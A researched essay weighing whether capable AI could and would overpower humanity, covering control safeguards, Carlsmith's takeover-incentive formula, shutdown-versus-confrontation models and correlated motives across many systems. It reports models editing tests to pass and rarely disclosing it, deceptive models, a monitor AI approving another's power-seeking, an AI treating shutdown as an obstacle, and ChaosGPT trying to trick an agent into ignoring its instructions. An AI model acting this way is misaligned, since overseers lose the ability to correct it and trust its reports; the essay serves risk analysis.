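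A bigger problem is that comparing an AI with people who have AI assumes that their AI is on their side. In his reply about the balance of power, Karnofsky said that it might not be. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by suggesting that simpler, more reliable systems oversee more capable ones. That could work if the simple systems can understand what the capable ones are doing. But it means their claim about ability depends partly on a claim about the motives of the AIs helping people.

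The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion by looking at politics. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) says he thinks power comes largely from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and that training AI on tasks like coding doesn't build much of either. He argues that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, and that skill brings power, then physicists should be running the world.

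But Patel also thinks intelligence matters a great deal for groups. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. A commenter on the essay argues that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI, cooperating towards the same goals, would have this collective advantage without needing a charismatic leader. The copies might not cooperate, but Patel's example is still less reassuring about a large AI population than about a single brilliant AI kept in isolation, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else.

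### The argument from slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is how slowly people put new technology to use. The benefits of electric dynamos in factories did not appear in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganise the work and train people differently. AI has its own delays at every stage, which Narayanan describes roughly as follows.

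| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Capable systems are still unreliable, and the last details take longest |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning curves and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Software personalised for each user | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

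Organizations adopt AI even more slowly for high-stakes uses, and hospitals have good reason to be cautious. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was using doctors' own diagnoses to predict the disease.

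An AI can directly affect only what it has access to, which limits its ability to take over. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to let an AI make consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable at lesser ones. If a robot sent to get paperclips broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Many limits on an AI's power also come from laws and institutions, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

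The speed of AI adoption is disputed. A survey from August 2024 found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but that this use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that later evidence is mixed. People have taken up AI at unprecedented speed, which suggests that the barriers are lower than history implies, but there was still no visible effect on the economy as a whole. That could mean slow integration or the early part of a *J-curve*, in which firms spend years reorganising before productivity rises. People who expect fast adoption add that today's figures are weak evidence about future systems that could learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems.

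Slow adoption of AI would not by itself rule out a later takeover. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from there to treating AI as continuous with past technologies. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the more cautious forecaster, Ege Erdil, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while his opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives more than 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades, and deliberately don't try to describe what comes after it. Their argument can therefore be right about the next ten years without settling the question of takeover after that.

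Average adoption may also be the wrong measure. An AI wouldn't need every hospital and law firm to depend on it if a few important organisations did. AI companies are among the quickest adopters. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a workshop on automated AI research in issue 443 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). The participants concluded that human oversight of that research would probably decline as AI did more of it, and that faster progress would make it harder to notice and correct misaligned systems.

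Bottlenecks protect people only when they slow attackers more than defenders, and slow institutions can hold back defence too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that in some domains, protective measures depend more than threats do on real-world work that AI can't speed up much. For example, a software attack might take a day to prepare, while the organisations it threatens take a year to replace their equipment. The paper also predicts that AI will speed up some safety research, and suggests that spreading capabilities widely could help preserve checks on power.

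### Withholding power from a skilled system

The adoption figures measure power that people grant to AI. An AI could also take power without approval, for example by stealing a password. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore also requires that people can stop a skilled AI from doing so. They think people can, and wrote in the September 2025 guide that controlling AI without aligning it is possible, doesn't seem particularly hard, and needs no scientific breakthrough.

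Most of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose for controlling AI come from ordinary engineering and computer security. Under the principle of *least privilege*, each system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a process automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Auditors test systems before and during use, and monitors call in a person when something looks wrong. Designers can also make an AI's actions reversible. They don't want a human to approve every decision, because the human would end up approving decisions without scrutiny or a less careful competitor would win the business.

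The main appeal of these safeguards is that they don't require knowing what the AI wants. Similarly, requiring two signatures on large payments protects a company even if it doesn't know whether any of its employees are thieves. But such safeguards work in business partly because most employees are honest and no thief is vastly better at computing than the people who designed the controls. A very capable AI might get around several of them at once, particularly if the same model is also writing the security software.

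Some AI systems might behave well through every test and seek power only later. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Defenders can use AI to detect deception, and they can examine a model's internals, an advantage employers don't have with their employees. How useful this is depends on how well people can interpret those internals, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that this will take investment.

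Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out military AI because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs deeper analysis. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it leaves a large gap in any case against takeover. Armed forces already control the kind of power a takeover would need, and rivalry gives them a reason to hand decisions to machines quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also see an "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end, but expect the resulting risks to discourage people from giving up too much control. Customers do reject products that fail visibly, but they have no reason to reject one that works well, even if its owner is gradually losing the ability to overrule it.

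### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND, examined the narrower question of whether AI could wipe out humanity using each of three commonly feared catastrophes: nuclear war, disease and malicious geoengineering. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, described the work for a general audience in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The article's summary states that "a little math" shows extinction wouldn't be easy.

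ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that researchers found extinction by AI to be possible but extremely difficult. Vermeer, one of the researchers, doesn't conclude that people should stop AI research, but he wants stronger safety measures and planning. The finding is a useful correction to accounts that treat extinction as the obvious result of losing a conflict with AI. However, the researchers worked through particular scenarios, so their finding can't rule out a route they didn't consider.

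The Sociable reports that, short of extinction, AI could still cause considerable devastation under three conditions:

- someone programs it to do so;
- it has enough access to critical systems;
- it has the power to make decisions.

The list separates the objective from the other two conditions, which concern what the AI is in a position to do. It doesn't include raw skill. People control access and decision-making authority, at least at first, so the list supports Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to withhold power. It fits less well with misalignment, where an AI could acquire a harmful objective in training without anyone programming it in.

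RAND's study is much weaker evidence about takeover than about extinction. Causing extinction means reaching everybody, including people in remote places, whereas conquerors have rarely needed to kill a whole population to rule it. But takeover is harder in one respect, because an AI that wanted to govern people would have to keep governing them for as long as they resisted. So we can't simply infer the odds of takeover, high or low, from RAND's finding. Sceptics get some independent support from Bales, who considers the case for expecting AI to gain extreme power speculative.

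### Whether people would hand power over

Everything so far assumes that people want to keep control, but they might give it away because relying on AI is cheaper or more convenient. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, reports one by Krook in which people outsource decisions to AI, never challenging the systems, until they reach a tipping point and lose control of society. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, summarises a related argument by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre expects increasingly autonomous AI to absorb power from people instead of giving it to them as a tool does, and they could end up disempowered even if nothing kills them.

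These scenarios show that people may not bother to withhold power from AI, not that they couldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that companies have strong reasons to keep control of systems that make expensive mistakes. They also consider gradual harms such as inequality and the concentration of power more important than a rogue superintelligence, though unlikely to be existential. Their argument about companies is most convincing while AI makes obvious mistakes. Once AI usually makes better decisions than managers do, it may be sensible for each firm to keep delegating more to it, even if the combined effect is to leave humans with little say.

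Even if no AI sought control at first, a gradual handover would lower the skill that a later takeover requires, since an AI that already runs a power grid, for example, doesn't have to break into it. Delegation would also weaken Patel's point about authority and trust. Rulers need cooperation because they need people to do things for them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that automating key functions of the state could reduce the human support needed to seize or consolidate power. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders from a ruler they consider illegitimate, but their refusal matters much less if machines do their jobs.

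### Early signs that the view is wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, and consider this more likely if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates AI research and each generation builds a better one. They think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about all of it. Early evidence is therefore especially valuable, because there would be little time to adjust if the whole view failed at once.

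They already expect progress on benchmarks, so it would not be such evidence. A better sign would be AI agents completing open-ended research that expert reviewers accept, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether agents can do this. Even that would show only that AI can speed up the invention of new methods. Narayanan expects adoption to remain slow after that, and in his July talk he said that he was not very worried about self-improvement.

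The relevant evidence for the claim about conversion into power comes from outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be weaker if organisations began giving AI control of consequential systems before it had a record of reliability, and they name the speed of adoption as something to watch. Their case would be weaker still if AI systems repeatedly gained access that nobody had granted them, or persuaded people to take serious risks against their own interests. Researchers can look for both behaviours under controlled conditions while the systems are still weak enough to contain.

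They can also test the safeguards by giving a capable model limited access and a reason to exceed it, then checking whether the controls hold as models improve. If the controls failed more often with each generation, people would have a warning before any system was strong enough to overpower them. If the controls kept holding, the result would be less conclusive, since the models might not have been trying hard to get past them.

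## Whether greater ability changes the motivation to try

If there is a 40% chance that AI will be able to overpower humanity and a 30% chance that it will be motivated to try, the chance of both is 12% only if the two are independent, meaning that learning whether AI is able would not change our estimate of whether it is motivated. Otherwise, the chance of both could be very different from 12%.

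| Chance of motivation if AI is able | Chance of motivation if AI is not able | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 30% | 12% |
| 10% | 43% | 4% |

The overall chance of motivation is 30% in every row. Two people can therefore agree on the chance of each premise and still differ sixfold on the chance that both are true. Depending on how the premises are related, that chance could be as low as zero or as high as 30%.

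Greater ability might change what an AI wants, or it might leave those wants unchanged and make acting on them more worthwhile. Carlsmith's 2025 essay is mainly about how an AI's options affect what it does with the motives it already has.

### Carlsmith's prerequisites for seeking power

Carlsmith thinks people often appeal to instrumental convergence too loosely, and says he did so himself in earlier work. An AI will have other motives and options, and we have to compare them all. He groups the conditions for a deliberate takeover attempt into three sets.

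The **agency prerequisites** are about how the AI makes decisions. It must be able to search through possible plans and choose between them, and this planning must actually drive its behaviour. It must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, unlike many people who resolve to go to the gym every day. Its search must also include plans for seizing power. An AI that never considers such plans may be like an honest employee who never thinks of embezzling and would reject the idea if she did, or like a sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour but would happily do it if the idea occurred to him. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on the second case, because safety would then depend on a very capable AI continuing to miss plans it would like.

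The **motivation prerequisites** are that the AI cares at least a little about causing some outcome and looks far enough ahead to gain power and use it.

The **incentive prerequisites** are met when the AI judges its best plan for seizing power to be better, all things considered, than its best alternative. Carlsmith expects developers to build AI that meets, or nearly meets, the agency and motivation prerequisites, because an AI needs most of the same features to run a company or design an experiment. He is much less sure that the incentives will favour an attempt.

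Those incentives depend on ambition, inhibition, failure aversion and satisfaction with the best alternative, just as the employee's decision about stealing from her company does. An AI's ambition is lower if a takeover would wreck things it wants to use or force it to share control with allies that have different goals.

### The same motives at different odds

In symbols, the rough sum from the employee example is that the AI makes an attempt if

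*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

where *p* is its estimated chance of success, *A* is ambition, *I* is inhibition, *F* is failure aversion and *S* is satisfaction. This is a simplification. Carlsmith doesn't assume that an AI strictly calculates expected value, or that these attitudes are completely separate. A person might reject an option because choosing it over the alternative would be greedy, for example, and the formula has no obvious place for that. The formula also uses the AI's own estimate of its chances, so an overconfident AI might make an attempt that was bound to fail.

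Suppose *A* is 100, *I* is 20, *F* is 60 and *S* is 30. At even odds, the left side is 40 − 30 = 10, which is less than 30, so the AI doesn't try. At 95%, it is 76 − 3 = 73, and the AI does try. Its motives are exactly the same in both cases. Rearranging the formula gives the odds at which it switches:

*p* > (*S* + *F*) / (*A* − *I* + *F*) = 90/140, or about 0.64

The table changes one motive at a time.

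| Change to the motives | Odds needed for an attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Failure aversion rises from 60 to 600 | 93% |
| Inhibition rises from 20 to 75 | No odds are enough |
| Satisfaction rises from 30 to 85 | No odds are enough |
| Ambition falls from 100 to 25 | No odds are enough |

Fear of failure can make an AI demand better odds, but only the other three motives can deter one that is certain to win. For example, an AI with an ambition of 25 and a satisfaction of 30 would decline even if success were certain and it had no objection to the method, because it prefers what it already has.

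How closely real AI systems follow this kind of reasoning is an open question. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so an honest program couldn't pass every test. Half of the 600 runs included a note saying that a human auditor would review every change the model made to a file. A model that was inclined to cheat but weighed the odds should have cheated less in those runs, but the note had no effect that survived statistical correction. This is weak evidence, because the note threatened no penalty and the models may not have thought they were doing anything worth hiding. The transcript-labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues suggests that models do sometimes consider consequences, since Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answers according to how developers would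 use them. Current models seem to respond to some expected consequences and ignore others.

### When takeover would be easy

As in the employee's case, near-certain success makes failure aversion almost irrelevant, and a wide choice of methods makes inhibition matter less. Carlsmith says these advantages are separate but expects them to go together. The classic argument for expecting an AI takeover assumes both. The formula then reduces to *A* > *S*, so the AI attempts a takeover if it sees any advantage in having taken over.

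This is why the classic argument can work with only a weak form of instrumental convergence. Suppose an AI values control of the world at 31 and its present situation at 30. If it could take over with certainty, by a method it didn't mind, it would do so to gain one point. But it would need both of the advantages Carlsmith describes, a very high chance of success and a method it doesn't mind. If every method carried an inhibition of 20, even certain success would be worth only 11, less than the 30 it already has. If it had a method it didn't mind but only a 95% chance of success, and the same failure aversion of 60, an attempt would be worth about 26, and it would need a chance of about 99% to prefer trying.

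Having many routes to takeover helps an AI only if its inhibitions concern particular methods. An AI with a strict rule against killing might find a way to cause deaths that didn't match its own definition of killing. This is known as the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem. Greater ability makes it worse, because a more able AI is better at finding the gaps in its rules. Carlsmith thinks the problem may be manageable if developers can control an AI's inhibitions, since they could combine rules against lying, manipulation and hacking with a rule against taking over at all, which would apply to every route. The AI's ability doesn't settle the question about motivation, which is whether training can reliably produce such a rule and not just an imitation of it.

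*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives mathematical support for the link between easy takeover and the wish to attempt it. Tarsney treats one position as more powerful than another if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He finds that, when we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and more.

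Most real choices aren't like that, because they open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of choices and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals would prefer. His proof compares two abilities. If there are ten possible outcomes, the first is the ability to rule out any one of them, and the second is the ability to make any one of them three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest would prefer the first ability. An agent that wants only one outcome would prefer the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome, compared with 11% if it ruled out another. Which ability is more useful therefore depends on the agent's goals.

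For an agent that maximises expected utility, no position could be better than *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore more informative about AI with a good chance of gaining such power than about AI in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people come nowhere near it and seeking power is risky and takes effort and resources.

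Tarsney's result is good evidence that ability affects the incentive to try, but he doesn't claim that real AI will have anything like random goals, so Thorstad's objection to shuffled goals applies here as well. Having power by his definition also doesn't require taking it from anyone else. In his example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would happily accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza without depriving the others of it. People have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way.

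### When success is uncertain

If we don't assume that AI would win easily, all the terms in the formula matter again. Carlsmith thinks the literature has neglected these terms because it focused on AI that could take over the world alone.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) shows how much can depend on assuming that a takeover will succeed. In its model, an AI earns a fixed reward in every time step until people switch it off for good, which has some chance of happening in each step. The AI can instead take over, which always works, brings a one-time loss of reward and keeps it safe from then on. If the reward for one step is 1 and the AI values each step's reward 1% less than the previous step's, taking over is worth 99 minus that loss.

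The table uses Saklakov's formulas, except in the last column. He assumes that takeover always works, but the last column allows for failed attempts, after which people switch the AI off.

| Chance per step that people switch it off | Value of cooperating | Takeover that always works pays if it costs less than | Odds needed if the attempt costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 51% |
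| 5% | 17 | 82 | 17% |

When people are unlikely to switch the AI off, a takeover is worthwhile if it is certain to succeed and uses few resources, but an attempt with a 90% chance of success is not, even if it uses none. The AI's time horizon also matters. If it discounts future rewards by 10% per step and has a 1% chance of being off after each one, even a certain takeover that uses no resources isn't worthwhile. The AI would give up one step's reward to carry out the takeover, and it discounts later gains too heavily for them to make up the loss.

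Saklakov concludes that a sufficiently capable and far-sighted AI will confront humans unless it is strongly aligned or institutions restrain it. This follows partly from his definition of a misaligned AI as one with no aversion to harming or disempowering people. An AI could be misaligned in the broader sense used here, with some aims its developers didn't intend, and still be strongly averse to doing either.

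The table also suggests that greater ability could strengthen the motive indirectly. If people become readier to switch an AI off as it grows more able, cooperation becomes worth less to it, and it will accept worse odds of a successful takeover. People might still be right to become readier to intervene, since this can also lower the AI's chance of success. But a policy that makes the alternative to takeover very bad for the AI also gives it more reason to attempt one.

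Greater ability also doesn't always bring an attempt sooner. In Saklakov's model nothing changes over time, so an AI that would ever take over should do it at once. But a real AI might expect its odds to improve. With the motives from the earlier example, a 70% chance of success makes an attempt worth 38, slightly more than the 30 the AI gets from carrying on. If it expects a 95% chance next year, an attempt then would be worth 73, so it has good reason to behave well until then unless it thinks it will lose the opportunity first.

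### Ways that ability could weaken the motive

A more able AI may understand better what people want from it. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 65% to 86% of runs, either by editing the tests or by writing code to satisfy a test that contradicted the specification. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, none of the seven models they tried cheated in any of 280 runs. Much of the cheating apparently came from uncertainty about which instruction mattered more, and a model that better understood intentions might have resolved it without the added sentence.

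But the three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of runs and clearly told the user about it in only 27%, so understanding the problem didn't make them open about it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, observe that language models pick up a broad grasp of human norms from their training data, which led many researchers to think the problem of teaching values had become less pressing. But when they asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, some of the choices placed AI above people. Better understanding is therefore a much stronger reason to expect fewer accidents from more able AI than to expect better motives.

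Developers may also take more care with the motives of more able systems, because mistakes would be more dangerous. Carlsmith expects that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, slightly weaker AI systems will have put a great deal of effort into improving computer security and monitoring. With these stronger defences in place, an AI could be much more able without having a better chance of taking over. This depends on the weaker systems not siding with the AI they are supposed to guard, and on companies not neglecting precautions to stay ahead of their rivals.

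Training more able AI with more care may also be harder than it sounds, because developers want it to seek some kinds of power. An AI that runs a company has to win customers and acquire resources. Carlsmith points out that such an AI can't be averse to all power-seeking, only to the kinds people don't intend. A simple assistant could do its job with a much broader aversion.

Finally, ability can improve the alternatives to takeover. Levinstein and Rushing imagine an AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi. It could seize the world's chip factories, but it might get computing power more reliably from a healthy economy that keeps making and improving chips. It might even send out engineered microbes that calculate pi and can survive almost anywhere in the galaxy. A better planner finds more options both with and without takeover, so ambition and satisfaction may both rise with ability.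 The argument for restraint works only if satisfaction keeps up with ambition, and that depends on how much people let the AI gain by cooperating.

### Traits that count towards both premises

Ability and motivation also go together because an AI would need some of the same traits to decide on a takeover and to carry one out.

| Trait | What it adds to ability | What it adds to motivation |
|---|---|---|
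| Planning | The AI can find a route to power | It chooses actions for what they lead to |
| Long-range thinking | It can carry out a plan that takes months | It can value power that pays off only later |
| Awareness of its situation | It can spot weaknesses in human defences | Seizing power becomes one of the options it considers |
| Coherence | It doesn't abandon the plan halfway | It goes on wanting the same thing |

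Treating the premises as independent counts doubts about these traits twice. Suppose both premises require AI to become good at long-range planning, which has a 50% chance of happening. Suppose also that if it does, each premise independently has a 60% chance of being true. Each premise then has an overall probability of 30%, and multiplying the two gives 9%. The correct probability that both are true is 50% × 60% × 60%, or 18%. Carlsmith's 2021 report avoids this mistake by using conditional credences.

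Better planning can strengthen the motive to seek power, because power is most useful over a series of decisions. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts that power-seeking is instrumentally convergent, but *Misalignment or misuse?* replies that he mostly analyses single choices, whereas dangerous behaviour would probably unfold over many. An agent making a single choice can take the outcome it likes best, but one with many decisions ahead has more reason to put itself in a strong position first. The further ahead it can plan, the more it can benefit from doing so.

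Soares takes the strongest position on the overlap between ability and motivation, since he thinks an AI could hardly succeed at long tasks without wanting things. He argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that any ambitious plan keeps running into new obstacles, so a system that succeeds must be good at overcoming them. If people try to shut down an AI with this general skill, he expects it to treat them as one more obstacle.

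A later reviewer of the essay accepted the connection but described three ways disaster might still not follow. An AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and the desire for integrity could be stronger when the two conflict. Training might produce a kind of persistence that doesn't extend to betraying people. Or people could decline to build AI that pursues long-range goals by itself. The first possibility is the most important because it fits people so well. A determined entrepreneur may spend ten years getting past obstacles without considering murder. Persistence makes it more likely that an AI has some long-range aims, but doesn't determine whether its inhibitions outweigh them.

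Long-range ability doesn't always require long-range aims either. Carlsmith thinks many valuable tasks, including searching code for security flaws and judging whether another AI's actions look suspicious, don't require concern for the distant future. Others, such as helping a company grow over five years, probably require some. Training might also give an AI longer-range aims than anyone intended. For example, an AI taught to be harmless could come to care about preventing harm in the far future.

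### Whether abler models have more consistent aims

Researchers have begun to test whether coherence increases with ability. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500. They looked for circular preferences, where a model prefers one outcome to another, that outcome to a third, and the third to the first. Larger models had fewer of these, and the rate fell below 1% in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

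Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, gave this conclusion a harder test. They took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from much less desirable to much more, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model passed a comparison only if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it. For instance, a model that prefers a new hospital to a new park shouldn't switch to the park when the hospital gets better.

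| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence didn't rise steadily with size, since the middle-sized model did best both times. But every model did better when it could reason before answering, and reasoning is an important part of what makes recent AI capable. The test is strict, because a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, it shows that Mazeika and colleagues' original measure made the models look more consistent than they are.

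Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied models' mistakes rather than their preferences. They had models attempt the same tasks many times and separated consistent errors, such as always picking the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, from erratic ones, such as picking a different answer each time. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the erratic share of their errors became. Larger models were less erratic on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were often at least as erratic as smaller models. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

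These findings don't contradict those of Ajayi and colleagues as much as they seem to. Long reasoning is partly a sign of a hard question, and when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the models' errors became slightly less erratic. The erratic share of errors can also grow while both kinds of error become rarer. For example, if consistent errors fall from 20% of answers to 2% and erratic ones fall from 20% to 8%, the erratic share rises from half to four-fifths.

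Erratic models also offer limited reassurance because an AI that kept losing track of its aim would be less likely to attempt a takeover, but also less likely to succeed at one. Erratic behaviour is therefore evidence against both premises. If developers later build an AI that could carry out a long campaign against human resistance, it will have largely overcome this weakness, and the average behaviour of earlier models will be a poor guide to it. Its aims need not be bad, since an AI can be consistently honest as well as consistently ruthless.

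### Which kinds of dependence are well supported

The best-supported link between ability and trying is that better odds of success give an AI more reason to act on motives it already has. Almost any account of rational choice implies this, and people behave this way too. Levinstein and Rushing describe a mathematician who would cross the street for $10 million but wouldn't spend much of her life getting rich. The evidence that ability and trying depend on some of the same traits is also strong, at least for planning and awareness, because a deliberate takeover can hardly happen without them. Both links make it more likely that AI both could overpower humanity and would try than if the two were independent.

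The claim that greater ability makes an AI's values worse has much less support. The experiments on coherence give mixed results and don't show which aims a more coherent AI would have. The hope that greater ability makes values better is about equally uncertain, because an AI can understand people without caring about them, and companies may not choose to take extra care in training.

How much the well-supported link between ability and motivation matters depends on how many AI systems would attempt a takeover only if their odds improved. Suppose that 5% of the systems developers might build would attempt a takeover at even odds, another 25% would do so only if success were nearly certain, and the remaining 70% never would. Moving from even odds to near-certainty would then raise the chance that a given system makes an attempt from 5% to 30%. If the middle group were only 2%, the chance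 would rise only to 7%, and ability would make little difference to motivation. Tarsney says it would be especially interesting to calculate how likely an AI is to seek power when its chances are limited and failure would leave it much worse off. He leaves that calculation to future research because it needs well-founded assumptions about what goals AI will have and what it would risk by trying.

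## Whether an attempt becomes near certain once many AI systems could succeed

An AI with a 99% chance of never attempting a takeover may sound fairly safe, but people could end up depending on the restraint of hundreds of such systems at once. If each of *n* able systems independently has a chance *q* of trying, the chance that at least one tries is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

because (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> is the chance that every one of them holds back.

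| Chance that each system tries | 10 systems | 100 systems | 500 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

The chance of an attempt reaches 95% at roughly 3/*q* systems, which is 300 if *q* is 1% and 30,000 if it is 0.01%. Someone who accepts this argument can therefore expect an attempt even if they think nearly all AI systems that could succeed would behave well.

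The same arithmetic applies to repeated risks. In a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI has enough ability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if triggered. The trigger could be misalignment or a malfunction with no motive behind it. They expect economic and strategic pressure to create this state. After that, they write, "every deployment is a roll of the dice" unless the chance of misalignment or malfunction is zero.

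That condition is stricter than it needs to be. If the chance of disaster is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total over all future years is only about 2%. Repeated risks add up to near-certainty only if they don't fall quickly. Stix and colleagues observe that most of the pathways they map end in loss of control, but we can't infer how likely each pathway is from how many there are. They also count disasters that people eventually contain after heavy losses, so their conclusion covers more than takeover.

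### When systems share their motives

The formula is correct only if the systems choose independently, and AI systems probably won't. Copies of one model have the same *weights*, the numbers developers adjust in training that determine how the model responds. If the model wouldn't attempt a takeover in some situation, running a million copies in that situation doesn't create a million separate chances of an attempt.

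Suppose there are 500 systems, each with a 1% chance of trying. If they come in ten groups of 50, and each group shares the same motives, the chance that any system tries is about 10%. If all 500 share the same motives, it is 1%. Real copies would fall somewhere between identical and independent, because they receive different instructions and meet different situations. A model might behave well in a million ordinary conversations and still behave badly when it meets an unusual situation.

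Uncertainty about training methods has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the usual method produces systems that never try, and a 10% chance that it produces systems that each have a 10% chance of trying. The chance that any one system tries is again 1%. But the chance that at least one of the 500 systems tries is about 10%, and adding more systems would hardly raise it.

Shared motives make an attempt less likely but more dangerous, even though an average of five systems try in every one of these examples. If the systems are independent, a handful will probably try, and more than 480 able systems will be left that might help people stop them. If all 500 share the same motives, there will probably be no attempt. But if there is one, every system will take part, and people will have no AI of comparable ability on their side.

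Shared motives can make a takeover more or less likely, depending on how many systems it requires. The table assumes five systems, each with a 10% chance of trying, and shows the chance that enough of them try.

| Systems needed | Independent motives | Identical motives |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 10% |

Variety among AI systems is dangerous if any one of them could win alone, and a great protection if they could only win together.

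### Carlsmith's global vulnerability

Carlsmith uses the term *global vulnerability* for situations in which humanity keeps its power only because people restrict what AI can do, because AI systems with a real chance of success choose not to seek power, or both. In the extreme case, a single AI could take over the world alone. He thinks people may well be able to avoid that case, but mainly because other powerful AI systems will be there to keep any one of them in check. People would then depend on the motives of those other systems, so he expects global vulnerability in the broader sense to be much harder to avoid.

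He calls power-seeking *unilateral* if one system is enough to cause the loss of control, and *multilateral* if it takes several. He suggests counting each copy of a model as a separate system for this purpose.

Several AIs can seek power at the same time with or without coordinating. In one of Carlsmith's examples of coordination, an AI assigned to monitor another sees that the other is seeking power and approves its actions anyway. The two don't have to exchange messages if each can predict what the other will do. In his example without coordination, one company's leading model goes rogue, and people ask a second company's model to help stop it. The second model then goes rogue too, but neither helps the other.

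The argument from numbers applies directly only to unilateral power-seeking, where one willing system is enough. A coordinated takeover also requires systems that can and will work together, and some might do better by making a deal with humans. Anyone who predicts an uncoordinated takeover has to explain why so many systems would go rogue at about the same time. If they did so years apart, people could deal with one system before the next went rogue.

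Similar training could explain the timing because, as Amodei argued, systems from different companies might go wrong in the same way at once. Carlsmith adds that motives may be correlated across successive generations of a model. Even if both are right, the systems might not cooperate.

### Motives that people supply

Even if training never gave an AI a reason to take over, a person could tell it to. In April 2023, Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* described an experiment with Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model plan and carry out a series of steps. A user gave a version called ChaosGPT several goals, including "destroy humanity" and "establish global dominance".

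ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It also asked another AI agent to research weapons. The other agent replied that it was focused only on peace, so ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to Google. When Vice published its article, the project had had no effect beyond two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

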